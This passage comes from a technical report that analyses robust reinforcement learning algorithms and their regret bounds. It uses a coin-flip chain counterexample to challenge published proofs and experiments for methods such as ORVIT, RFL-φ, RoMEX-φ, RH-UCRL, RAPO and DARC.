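Ghosh and colleagues attribute the exponential term to the hardness of KL-robust control, not to their proof. This is partly true for online learning, since the chain with a KL radius of ln 2 needs about 2ⁿ episodes. But the required exponent in this example grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas theirs grows with the square of the horizon. The difficulty in the chain also comes from reaching the bottom, not from the KL backup. Wang and colleagues report that early bounds for KL sets with a generative model contained a factor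 of exp(1/(1 − γ)), which later work removed. Their own bound has no factor exponential in the effective horizon. On the chain, a learner with a generative model could sample both bottom actions immediately.

### ORVIT's lower bounds and experiments

The August 2025 proof sketch by Ghosh and colleagues does not establish that their stated lower bounds match the upper bounds in their dependence on S. They construct a family of S environments with only three states each, so S in the resulting bound counts environments, although the theorem presents it as the number of states. For χ² sets, this lower bound also conflicts with their own upper bound, which for a three-state problem does not grow with the size of the family.

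For KL sets, the theorem in the AAAI version has 1 − P_min in the denominator, but the introduction and the comparison table have P_min. If P_min is 0.01, the sample sizes from the two formulas differ by a factor of 99. The proof sketch supports 1 − P_min, and with that denominator the upper and lower bounds do not depend on P_min in the same way either.

The experiments compare ORVIT with ORBIT and with UCB-VI, a standard non-robust algorithm. The tasks are the Gambler's problem, in which a player bets on a biased coin until reaching a target or going broke, and Frozen Lake on a 4 × 4 grid. Ghosh and colleagues used horizons of 40 and 80, a χ² radius of 0.05 and a KL radius of 0.1, and averaged results over 10 runs of about 2,000 episodes each. ORVIT had the lowest robust regret on both tasks and needed the fewest episodes to reach a given accuracy.

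These results are evidence that ORVIT works well on small problems, but the χ² tests could not have revealed a severe bottleneck. By the inequality above, a state that the worst-case dynamics reach with certainty must appear in at least one training episode in 7 when H = 40, and in at least one in 47 when H = 80. Over 2,000 episodes with the same policy, such a state would appear at least 42 times on average. A chain with a radius of 1 and 15 or 20 transitions would be a more demanding test.

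### The same chain under total variation

The chain becomes harmless under an ordinary TV set, although Ghosh and colleagues regard TV as the set that causes the difficulty. A radius of 0.4 is enough to raise the probability of a downward move from 0.5 to 0.9. But TV also lets Nature create new transitions, and sending the process straight to the state worth 0 does more harm than sending it down. At every level, Nature therefore moves 0.4 of probability from the safe state to the state worth 0 and leaves the probability of moving down at 0.5.

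The worst-case dynamics now reach the bottom no more often than training does. At the bottom, they also divert 0.4 of the probability after the right action, which leaves that action worth 0.3. Taking the wrong action there loses 0.3 × 0.5²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the learner can ignore the bottom. But the robust value of the whole problem falls to about 0.2, compared with 0.94 under the χ² set. Learning is easy here because the worst case is mostly a direct loss that no choice of action can prevent.

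If we restrict the TV set to the nominal support, the problem returns. Nature can no longer send the process from the upper levels to the state worth 0, so it again raises the downward probability to 0.9. The result, including the ratio of 127,000, is the same as for the χ² set of radius 0.64. With a radius of 0.5, the restricted TV set lets nature make the descent certain.

The state worth 0 is a fail state, so the ordinary TV result agrees with what He and colleagues proved about such states. They note that their result does not carry over to KL and χ² sets. In the chain, it fails because a KL or χ² adversary at the upper levels can only reweight the two next states that already occur in training, and the worse of those leads towards the decision at the bottom.

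### Charging Nature for its changes

The regularised robust MDP, also called a penalised or soft robust MDP, replaces the radius with a penalty on Nature of β times the distance of each change from P°. As β grows, changes are penalised more heavily and the problem approaches an ordinary MDP. He et al. adapted ORBIT to this version. The table gives the next-step value in the backup and ORBIT's regret, up to logarithmic factors.

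| Penalty | Worst-case next-step value, including the penalty | Regret of ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | E°[min(V, V_min + β)] | C_vr S^(3/2)AH² + √(C_vr S²AH⁴K) |
| KL | −β ln E°[exp(−V/β)] | G × [C_vr SAH + √(C_vr SAH²K)], where G = 1 + β√S exp(H/β) |
| χ² | max over η of { E°[min(V, η)] − Var°[min(V, η)]/(4β) } | (1 + H/β) × [C_vr S²AH² + √(C_vr S³AH⁴K)] |

The TV and KL backups need no search over an extra variable, which makes them faster to compute. For TV, this also removes a factor of √S from the main term of the regret bound. The KL version no longer needs a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities, but its regret bound contains exp(H/β), which is very large when β is small compared with the horizon. For all three penalties, He and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(C_vr K), so a penalty does not remove the dependence on C_vr.

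A penalty can make C_vr much smaller, however. An uncertainty set lets Nature use the full radius at every transition, whereas a penalty applies to each transition that Nature changes, so a long sequence of changes is worthwhile only if the total harm exceeds the total penalty. In the chain, forcing one downward move with certainty incurs a KL penalty of β ln 2. For 20 moves the penalty is 13.9β, and Nature can gain at most 1. The table shows the exact results for n = 20.

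| β | Worst-case probability of the bottom, if the policy takes the wrong action there | Loss of robust value from the wrong action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000026 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.31 |

The chain is harmless for β = 1 and very hard for β = 0.05. The change happens around β = 0.07, where the penalty for a certain descent equals the possible gain.

For a deterministic policy, the worst-case dynamics under a KL penalty reweight each nominal episode in proportion to exp(−return/β). Returns lie between 0 and H, so the probability of any state rises by a factor of at most exp(H/β). This bound is enough because ORBIT's guarantee needs C_vr only for deterministic policies. If β is at least H, C_vr is below 2.72 and the bottleneck disappears, but Nature then has little freedom to change the dynamics. Smaller values of β give more protection but allow C_vr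 to grow exponentially in H/β.

The factor G in ORBIT's bound also grows in proportion to β when β is very large, even though the problem is then almost an ordinary MDP, so this growth must come from the analysis, as with the KL bound at small radii. He and colleagues used a KL penalty with β = 0.1 in their experiments. In Frozen Lake, where H = 25, this makes exp(H/β) more than 10¹⁰⁸, but ORBIT still converged within 1,000 episodes with its hand-tuned bonus.

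## Can function approximation supply information about rarely visited states?

The algorithms described so far keep a table with a separate estimate for every state and action, so data from one state provide no information about another. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula with far fewer parameters than there are states, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. If the same parameters govern a car's gentle slides and violent skids, data from gentle slides provide some evidence about violent skids.

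Function approximation could ease the bottleneck, but only if data from common states can be used to estimate the parameters that matter in rare ones. The approximating formula must also still fit the value function after a robust backup, and this condition is harder to meet than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A robust backup can leave the function class

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability x and otherwise to a state worth 0, where x is a known feature of the current state and action. The ordinary next-step value is x, which is linear, so a learner can fit it at common values of x and extend it to rare ones. With a total variation (TV) set of radius 0.2, Nature moves up to 0.2 of probability to the worthless state, and the value becomes max(x − 0.2, 0), which has a kink at x = 0.2. A line fitted to data with x above 0.5 predicts −0.2 at x = 0, where the true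 value is 0.

The next backup starts from the fitted function, so such errors can build up over an episode. Theorists usually exclude them by assuming completeness, which means the robust backup of any function in the class is also in the class. Ghosh and colleagues note that robust values may have no low-dimensional approximation even when the nominal values do.

### Uncertainty about shared factors

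Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the kink by changing the uncertainty set. They start from a linear MDP, in which every transition is a mixture of m shared distributions called factors:

P°(s′ | s, a) = Σ over i of φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′).

The weights φᵢ(s, a) are known, non-negative and sum to 1. The factors μᵢ are unknown and may differ from step to step. Nature may replace each factor with any distribution within ρ of it, and the change applies to every state-action pair that uses the factor. The resulting uncertainty set is called d-rectangular, after the usual symbol for the number of factors.

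Because the weights are non-negative and Nature chooses each factor separately, the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ over i of φᵢ(s, a) wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the worst-case mean of the next-step value under factor i. Robust values are therefore linear in the features, and the learner has to estimate only m numbers per step. In the example above, one factor leads to the state worth 1 and the other to the state worth 0. Nature can lower the first factor's mean to 0.8 and cannot lower the second, so the value is 0.8x, a straight line.

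The adversary is also weaker with this set. Every mixture of changed factors lies within ρ of the original mixture, so the new set is contained in the ordinary TV set of the same radius. At x = 0.5, Nature can lower the value to 0.3 under the ordinary set but only to 0.4 under the new one.

#### The algorithm and its rate

Liu and Xu's algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step. For a cap η, it regresses min(V(s′), η) on the features of the observed state-action pairs. The i-th coefficient estimates the capped mean under factor i. The algorithm then chooses η separately for each factor to maximise that estimate minus ρη. This is the TV dual formula with V_min = 0, which holds because Liu and Xu, like Panaganti and colleagues, assume a fail state. The algorithm then adds an exploration bonus and acts greedily.

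The analysis covers only TV because the KL and χ² dual formulas apply a nonlinear function to the regression estimate. For KL, the learner must take the logarithm of an estimate of E[exp(−V/ν)], which can be as small as exp(−H/ν). With H = 10 and ν = 1, the logarithm can magnify a small regression error by a factor of about 22,000.

The stated average gap to the best robust value after K episodes is of order m²H²/√K, which does not depend on the number of states or actions. We-DRIVE-U, a later algorithm by Liu, Wang and Xu, improves this to mH × min(H, 1/ρ)/√K, according to Ghosh and colleagues, who also report a lower bound only a factor of √H smaller. With m = 10 factors, H = 20 steps and ρ = 0.2, the newer rate is 40 times smaller, so reaching the same accuracy takes 1,600 times fewer episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

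Neither rate contains a visitation ratio, because a TV adversary that can use a fail state makes no other state more likely. Bounds on nominal error therefore extend to the worst case because of the fail state rather than linearity. An ordinary table is itself a linear model with one factor per state-action pair, so without a fail state or a similar assumption, the two-state example of Lu and colleagues would be a linear problem with four factors and regret that grows linearly.

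### What features reveal about an unvisited state

In the two-state example, training never reaches the bad state, and the two possible environments differ only in which action is better in that state. Suppose two factors describe the transitions and the rewards are known. In the good state, both actions put all their weight on factor 1. In the bad state, one action puts weight 0.9 on factor 1 and the other puts 0.5. The learner can tell from the training data that factor 1 always leads to the good state. No state is worth more than the good state, so the action with the larger weight on factor 1 is at least as good as the other, and the learner can choose correctly without visiting the bad state.

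The missing information, however, came from the feature map, not the data. The algorithm receives the weights as an input, and the two environments have different weights in the bad state. Specifying those weights therefore requires already knowing which action is better. If each state-action pair has its own factor instead, the feature map is the same in both environments, and the algorithm still cannot use the data to tell them apart.

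Features do help when the designer knows how a rare state resembles common ones but not what the resemblance implies. For example, an engineer may know that a skid at 60 km/h combines the same tyre and brake effects as manoeuvres on a test track, but not how strong those effects are. The engineer can then estimate their strength from the track data.

#### A second gap, with no rare states

Linear models with uncertain factors also create an information problem that tabular models do not have. The following example is original to this report. From the start state, action a uses factors 1 and 2 with weight ½ each, and action b uses only factor 3. The next state is either a good state worth 1 or a fail state worth 0. Factor 3 leads to the good state with probability 0.55. The TV radius is 0.2.

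| Environment | Probability of the good state under factor 1 | Under factor 2 | Nominal value of a | Robust value of a | Robust value of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Both environments produce the same training data, because the learner only ever sees the average of factors 1 and 2. But a is better in environment A and b is better in environment B, so every learner has expected regret of at least 0.025K in one of them. The problem has a fail state, and C_vr is below 1.5. No state is rare, yet the nominal data do not determine the uncertainty set. (Under the ordinary TV set, the robust value of a would be 0.3 in both environments.)

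A √K rate therefore also requires training data that separate the factors. Liu and Xu chose online learning partly to avoid assumptions about how well a dataset covers the optimal policy, but some coverage of the feature directions is still needed. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, describe both linear algorithms as relying on coverage assumptions.

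Coverage can also be too weak. If training contains only the weight pairs (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49), the learner must recover factor 1 by taking 50 times the second average minus 49 times the first. This magnifies independent errors in the two averages about 70-fold, so the learner needs about 4,900 times as much data to compensate.

### RFL-φ: learned dual functions and confidence sets

RFL-φ (Robust Fitted Learning), which Ghosh, Atia and Wang introduced in December 2025, does not assume the linear structure. The user supplies a class F of candidate value functions, which must satisfy completeness, and a class G of dual functions.

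The dual functions make the backup affordable. An exact robust backup would require a separate search over η for every state and action. RFL-φ instead learns one function g(s, a) that returns a suitable η for each pair. For TV with a fail state, this amounts to choosing g to maximise the average over the training data of

min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρ g(s, a).

An unrestricted function can take any value at each pair, so the best one gives each pair its own best η. But the average weights each pair by how often it occurs in training, so a learned g can be badly wrong in a rare state while its average error stays small.

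RFL-φ keeps a confidence set of all value functions that nearly satisfy the robust Bellman equation on the data collected so far. In each episode, it picks the function in this set that predicts the highest value at the start, plays the corresponding greedy policy and adds the new data. The confidence set replaces the visit-count bonus used in ORBIT.

#### The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension

The regret bound depends on how often new data can surprise the learner. The residual of a candidate f at step h is fₕ minus the robust backup of fₕ₊₁, which is zero everywhere if f is correct. Let ξ stand for a residual, and let μ be a distribution of state-action pairs that some policy generates in training. Then μ is ε-independent of earlier distributions μ₁, …, μⱼ if some residual satisfies

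|E_μ[ξ]| > ε + √( Σ over i ≤ j of E_μᵢ[ξ]² ).

In other words, a candidate can look nearly right on average under all the earlier distributions and still be clearly wrong under the new one. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D, is the length of the longest sequence in which every distribution is independent of its predecessors at some common level of at least ε. Structured classes can have a small D even when there are enormously many states. For linear classes, Ghosh and colleagues put D at about m.

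Their theorem bounds the robust regret by a term of order H × B × √(DK), up to logarithmic factors that include the sizes of F and G, plus an error term for an imperfect dual class. B bounds the size of the dual loss and equals H × min(H, 1/ρ) for TV, H(1 + √ρ) for χ² and Hρ for KL.

The KL value cannot be right for small radii, because it would make the regret vanish as ρ approaches zero. At ρ = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, which still takes data to learn. The 2026 multi-agent paper by the same three authors uses a factor that never falls below 1.

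#### The bound on a chain of coin flips

Ghosh and colleagues say they rely on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension rather than coverage coefficients or visitation ratios. They also compare their tabular result favourably with He and colleagues' bound, which contains C_vr. The chain of n fair coin flips from the section on KL and χ² sets provides a test, because it has only n + 4 states and two actions.

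A suitable function class for the chain can be very small. If the learner knows everything except which action at the bottom is right, F needs two functions at the step when the process can reach the bottom, one for each action that could be right, and one function at every other step. A single dual function per step is enough. Completeness holds exactly. D is at most 1 because the class contains only one non-zero residual, and its average size is the same under every greedy policy.

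The next table compares the waiting times calculated earlier for the chain with the new bound, again for a χ² radius of 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| n | Average steps before the first visit to the bottom | Stated sample complexity with full tables | Stated sample complexity with the two-function class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
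| 40 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 60 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |

At n = 60, the theorem guarantees a good policy long before the learner has any evidence about the decision that determines the policy's robust value. The same contradiction arises for KL with a radius of ln 2. The bound grows polynomially with n, but the chain requires exponentially many episodes, so the bound is false for χ² and KL sets of fixed radius.

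The dimension D does not reflect the difficulty because it depends only on training distributions. At n = 20, a wrong belief about the bottom produces an average residual of about one in two million. The resulting loss would be equally small in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it is larger in the robust setting.

#### Where the proof changes dynamics

The proof correctly begins by bounding how far the policy's predicted value exceeds its robust value. The bound is the sum of the expected residuals over the H steps, taken under the policy's worst-case dynamics. A few lines later, the same sum appears without a label for the dynamics, and in the last line it becomes an expectation under the nominal dynamics. Everything that follows, including the use of D, concerns nominal visits.

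No stated assumption justifies the switch for KL and χ². Completeness concerns the function class, and the assumptions about the dual functions concern errors averaged over training data. Support inclusion keeps C_vr finite, but C_vr can still be enormous. In the chain with n = 20, the residual at the bottom has a weight of 1 in the first expectation and about one in a million in the second. Inserting C_vr would be one way to relate the two expectations.

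For TV, Ghosh and colleagues also assume fail states, which could justify the step, but the proof does not use them for this purpose. A repair would also have to account for the signs of the residuals, because D limits average residuals, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. These errors may no longer cancel when the worst-case dynamics visit some states less often.

#### CartPole

The experiments use CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. Ghosh and colleagues trained a neural-network version, RFL-TV, for 500 episodes in the standard environment and then changed the physics. With poles from 25 to 200 per cent of the original length, RFL-TV scored close to 500 throughout, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. When they cut the pushing force by 40 to 80 per cent, RFL-TV scored roughly 150 to 400,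 and the standard algorithm DQN scored below about 260.

These results provide little evidence about the bottleneck, because a fallen pole ends the episode and so acts as a fail state, and because the program explores with random actions instead of confidence sets.

The printed pseudocode also does not compute a robust backup. With v as the next-state value, it defines the term

c = max(g − v, 0) − (1 − ρ)g.

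A correct TV backup would choose g to minimise the average of c and use −c as the worst-case next-step value. The pseudocode instead trains g to bring c close to zero, then uses v + c. A network that always outputs g = 0 makes c exactly zero, which reduces the backup to the ordinary one. If the code matches the pseudocode, the gains must come from something other than a correct TV backup.

### Several agents

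In a robust Markov game, several agents act at once and each has its own uncertainty set. The aim is to find an equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. Robust regret is the sum over episodes of the largest gain any agent could have made by deviating.

A game with one agent is a robust MDP, so every lower bound in the earlier sections also applies to games. Adding agents multiplies the number of joint actions, and four agents with five actions each have 625. The sample complexity of MORNAVI, the tabular algorithm from *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, grows in proportion to that number. An earlier decentralised method by Ma and colleagues instead restricts the radius, which, according to Ghosh and colleagues, must not exceed the larger of ε/(SH²) and p_min/H. With ε = 0.1,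 20 states, 10 steps and p_min = 0.01, the limit is 0.001, so Nature can do little to make rare states common.

Zheng and Lin (2026) extended the linear approach to games with TV sets. Ghosh and colleagues report a sample complexity of order H³m² min(H, 1/ρ)²/ε² and a lower bound smaller by a factor of H. These rates match those of We-DRIVE-U. Since one-agent problems are a special case, the guarantee must likewise exclude unreachable decisive states and factors that training cannot separate. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

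#### RoMEX-φ

RoMEX-φ (Robust Multi-Agent Exploration) combines the learned dual functions of RFL-φ with an existing non-robust method, MAMEX. For every combination of deterministic policies, it estimates each agent's robust value and subtracts a penalty for violating the robust Bellman equation on past data. It then uses the results as payoffs in a one-shot game and uses an oracle to find an equilibrium, which the agents play for one episode.

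The analysis handles the change of dynamics through a definition. The robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient, C_dc, is the smallest constant for which

Σₖ (predicted value − robust value of πᵏ) ≤ (1/μ) Σₖ Σ_{j<k} eⱼ(fᵏ) + μC_dc + cHC_dc

for every positive μ and c. Here eⱼ(fᵏ) is the mean squared residual of episode k's estimate over the nominal visits of episode j. The left side concerns worst-case dynamics and the right side concerns nominal data, so a finite C_dc is itself the assumption that nominal errors control worst-case ones. The main regret term is C_dc√K, so any bottleneck has to show up in the size of C_dc.

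On the chain with a χ² radius of 1, suppose the learner's estimates favor the wrong action at the bottom, so it plays that action in every episode. The predicted value is ½ and the robust value is 0, but each past episode contributes a squared residual of only ¼ × 2^(−n). The inequality therefore requires C_dc to be at least 2^(n−1), which is 524,288 for n = 20.

This contradicts the paper's further claim that C_dc is of order SA for full tables, up to logarithms. For this chain, SA is 48. Ghosh and colleagues also state that C_dc is small whenever a multi-agent version of the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension is small. The chain contradicts this too if the multi-agent version reduces to D when there is one agent. For TV, their sample complexities include a coefficient, C_cov, for the mismatch between worst-case and nominal distributions. For linear classes, they assume that nominal data cover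 the features that matter in the worst case. Their tabular KL and χ² results contain no such term, although the chain shows that one is necessary.

The experiment uses a game called Risky-Coordination, in which four agents each choose once between a safe and a risky action. The team falls into a trap with probability (0.6 + x) times the fraction of agents that choose the risky action, where x is zero in training. Ghosh and colleagues trained RoMEX-φ with a TV radius of 0.3 and compared it with MAMEX over three random seeds.

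| Shift x at test time | Return of RoMEX-φ | Return of MAMEX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.338 | 0.392 |
| 0.4 | 0.277 | 0.063 |

A training radius of 0.1 produced most of this gain, and radii above 0.2 added nothing measurable. The agents trained independently, without the equilibrium oracle, because listing every combination of policies would take too long. The game shows that caution helps when the trap becomes more likely, but it has no rarely visited decision, since each agent decides once, at the start of every episode. Agents that take risks in training also fall into the trap often.

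## What do methods that change the training dynamics or use target data achieve?

The earlier results mostly concern learners that sample only from the nominal dynamics, but many practical methods drop that restriction. Some change the environment during training so that the agent enters harmful states and practises there. Others collect some data in the environment where the policy will run, called the target, and combine them with plentiful data from the training environment, called the source. These methods normally aim to perform well in that one target environment, which does not guarantee good performance elsewhere in an uncertainty set.

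These methods can all be compared on the chain of 20 fair coin flips. In training, the agent reaches the decision at the bottom about once in 1.05 million episodes. If Nature may choose any downward probability between 0.1 and 0.9, it can make the agent reach that decision about once in 8 episodes.

### Adversaries and randomised simulators

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force at the points of contact that opposes the motion. The method, RARL, trains two policies in a simulator. The protagonist tries to perform the task, while the adversary applies forces to the robot and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Training alternates between the two policies, improving one while the other is frozen. If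 the adversary never changed, the protagonist might learn to counter only that adversary's forces.

Because the forces act during training, the agent can enter states that the undisturbed simulator rarely or never produces. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary pushes on the foot, so the agent practices recovering from stumbles. The largest permitted force serves as the radius.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, from different random starts. On four of five simulated robots, RARL had a higher average return than the same learning algorithm without an adversary, even when they tested both without disturbances. They report that very large forces make learning unstable. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can converge faster than the protagonist, which produces overly aggressive disturbances.

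An adversary that learns by trial and error can also face an exploration problem. Suppose that in the chain it starts by choosing each downward probability at random between 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the process reaches the bottom no more often than in ordinary training. Until it does, every episode returns 1, and the adversary has no evidence that pushing downwards lowers the return. Exploration is easier in locomotion, because a well-placed push makes the robot fall almost at once.

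Domain randomisation draws physical parameters such as mass or friction at random for each episode and trains the policy for the best average return, without an adversary. In the chain, drawing one downward probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and keeping it for the whole episode reduces the wait for the first visit to the bottom to about 154 episodes on average. Nearly all visits to the bottom come from episodes with a high draw, because each of the 20 flips is then likely to go down.

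Randomisation can thus supply the missing data if the designer randomises the right parameter over a wide enough range, but Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ. Maximising the average return is also different from maximising the robust value. EPOpt, which also randomises parameters, comes closer to the worst case by training on the episodes with the lowest returns.

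### RH-UCRL explores with both players

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary explore deliberately. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, assumes that the next state is an unknown function f(s, a, ā) plus noise, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. The learner fits a model that returns a prediction and an error margin. The theory requires that, with high probability, the true f lies within that margin of the prediction everywhere.

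For an agent policy π and an adversary policy π̄, let J⁺(π, π̄) be the highest expected return under any dynamics within the margins, and J⁻(π, π̄) the lowest. Episode t has four steps.

1. **Choose the agent's policy optimistically.** πₜ maximises the minimum of J⁺(π, π̄) over π̄.
2. **Choose the adversary's policy pessimistically.** π̄ₜ minimises J⁻(πₜ, π̄).
3. **Execute both policies** in the training environment for one episode.
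4. **Update the model** with the observed states and both players' actions.

At the end, RH-UCRL returns the agent policy that had the highest value of J⁻(πₜ, π̄ₜ).

Pessimism leads the adversary to explore. It assumes that unfamiliar transitions harm the agent and steers towards them, so it learns whether they do. In the chain, such an adversary would push downwards from the start, because the unknown outcome at the bottom might be worth 0. It would reach the bottom about once in 8 episodes.

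A short argument shows why executing the adversary matters. Let V* be the best robust value and V(πₜ) the robust value of the policy played. Optimism gives V* ≤ J⁺(πₜ, π̄ₜ), and pessimism gives V(πₜ) ≥ J⁻(πₜ, π̄ₜ). Hence

V* − V(πₜ) ≤ J⁺(πₜ, π̄ₜ) − J⁻(πₜ, π̄ₜ).

The right-hand side is the model's uncertainty about the one pair of policies the learner has just played, so the data come from the same paths on which errors count. In the analysis of ORBIT, errors accumulate along worst-case paths but the data come from nominal ones, and C_vr accounts for the conversion between them. RH-UCRL doesn't need this conversion because its data are no longer purely nominal.

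Its regret bound after T episodes is of order

L C^H β^H H^(3/2) √(TΓ),

where L limits how fast rewards change with the state and actions, β scales the error margins and Γ measures how hard the model is to learn. The constant C is (1 + L_f + 2L_σ) √(1 + L_π² + L_π̄²), in which the other L's are similar limits for the dynamics, the margins and the two policies. If all four equal 1, C is about 6.9, and C^H is about 250 million for ten steps. This exponential factor comes from prediction errors that grow from one step to the next, which is a separate problem from rare states. Curi and colleagues treat H as a constant.

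RH-UCRL was tested on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. After training, each policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall, although it trained for only 200 episodes and RARL trained for 1,000. On the inverted pendulum, it was the only algorithm to find a robust policy. One variant, whose adversary only played the best response to the current model, balanced the pendulum in training but failed against the new adversary.

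In another test, the adversary set the robot's mass. On the pendulum, the best-response adversary soon settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the agent did badly at other masses. These comparisons support using an exploring adversary. However, a trained adversary can show only that a policy is fragile, not that it is robust, because it may miss harmful disturbances.

The method also needs a training environment in which someone can apply the disturbances. Curi and colleagues give the example of engineers testing a braking system while changing the road surface. In the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, if an adversary could divert one transition in ten to the bad state, a few hundred episodes would reveal the better action there. This provides less access than a generative model, because the adversary can only steer the agent towards a state. The guarantee covers only disturbances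 that the adversary can produce.

### New states, or only new weights?

The dual formulas compute a worst-case value by giving harmful outcomes more weight, so a method can be cautious without disturbing the training episodes. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, base their method, RAPO, on the formula for KL sets. They argue that explicit adversaries leave parts of the uncertainty set unexamined and can make training unstable.

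According to the pseudocode, RAPO repeats the following cycle.

1. It plays episodes in the nominal environment.
2. For each state and action in those episodes, it draws several next states from an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters.
3. It computes a robust backup from these samples, in which a next state of estimated value V has a weight proportional to exp(−ηV). A neural network called AdvNet predicts the temperature η, and a projection keeps the weights within the KL budget.
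4. It updates the policy with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, using these backups as targets.
5. It raises the weight of the simulators whose next states have the lowest estimated values.

Reweighting alone cannot add an outcome that is missing from the samples, whatever the value of η. For the delivery robot, 99 per cent of batches of ten nominal samples do not include the stairwell.

The ensemble can produce next states that nominal data lack, such as a skid in a simulator with less friction. But the episode continues from the nominal next state, so the agent never acts in the skid and doesn't learn which way to steer. The value network has to extrapolate the skid's value. In the chain, the episodes in step 1 almost never reach the bottom, however the learner weights its samples.

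Other passages of the paper describe the method differently. The overall objective averages the returns of whole episodes in the reweighted simulators. Kim and Sreenath also say that removing both AdvNet and the reweighting leaves PPO trained on a mixture of simulators. If their program runs full episodes in the altered simulators, the agent does gain experience in new states, but that experience comes from randomisation. The reweighting then determines which simulators the agent encounters more often.

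AdvNet's loss, as printed, trains the network to lower the backup, whereas the dual formula requires the η that maximises it. The correct degree of caution therefore seems to depend on the projection.

#### RAPO's results

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. With five random seeds per setting, RAPO roughly matched PPO between 0.8 and 1.2 and had the most stable returns outside that range. Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting made the policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

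In the second task, a quadrotor carries a load on a flexible cable along a set path. The normal conditions have loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test has a load of 0.5 kg, a cable of 1 m and random forces up to twice as large.

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, normal conditions (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
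| PPO with randomised parameters | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The tracking errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crash look better than they are. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates rest on 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers. Even if RAPO completed all 20 flights, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its crash rate would be 14 per cent. The differences in tracking error are still large, and they show that RAPO extrapolates well to a heavier load. But the test covers only one altered environment, so it provides little evidence about the worst case over a KL set. It also includes no rare decision that training would miss.

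### Correcting the reward with target data

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that can practise freely in the source and collect a little experience in the target. According to He and colleagues, such work on adaptation complements the robust formulation.

Their algorithm, DARC, trains the policy on source episodes but adds a correction to the reward of each transition:

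Δr = ln P_target(s′ | s, a) − ln P_source(s′ | s, a).

Transitions that are common in the source environment but rare in the target receive a penalty, which keeps the agent from exploiting quirks of the simulator. Transitions that are equally likely in both environments need no correction.

DARC trains two classifiers to predict whether a sample came from the source or the target, instead of estimating the transition probabilities. One classifier uses s, a and s′, and the other uses only s and a. Each gives a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "target" to the probability of "source". The correction is the first classifier's log-ratio minus the second's. The subtraction removes the effect of having more data from one environment, or of visiting a state more often there.

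Suppose a car takes a bend fast 1,000 times on a dry source road and 100 times on an icy target road. With perfect classifiers, the numbers are:

| Outcome | Source | Target | First classifier | Second classifier | Δr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets round the bend | 900 | 20 | ln(20/900) = −3.81 | ln(100/1,000) = −2.30 | −1.50 |
| Spins | 100 | 80 | ln(80/100) = −0.22 | −2.30 | +2.08 |

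The spin receives a positive correction because it is rarer in the source than in the target. But the agent gets round the bend in most source episodes, so the average correction for driving fast is 0.9 × (−1.50) + 0.1 × 2.08 = −1.15. This average is always minus the KL divergence of the source distribution from the target one, so it is never positive. If driving slowly has the same outcomes on both roads, its correction is zero, and the agent will drive slowly unless driving fast brings more than 1.15 units of extra reward.

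Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is nearly optimal in the target if the best target policy earns almost as much in the source as it does in the target. DARC's return in the target is then below the optimum by at most twice the difference allowed between the best target policy's returns in the two environments. Returns here include a bonus for randomness in the policy.

In three of DARC's four main experiments, the source robot is intact and the target robot has one disabled joint. In the fourth, an obstacle exists only in the target. DARC matched or beat ordinary learning in the target on three of the four tasks, with 5 to 10 times less target experience.

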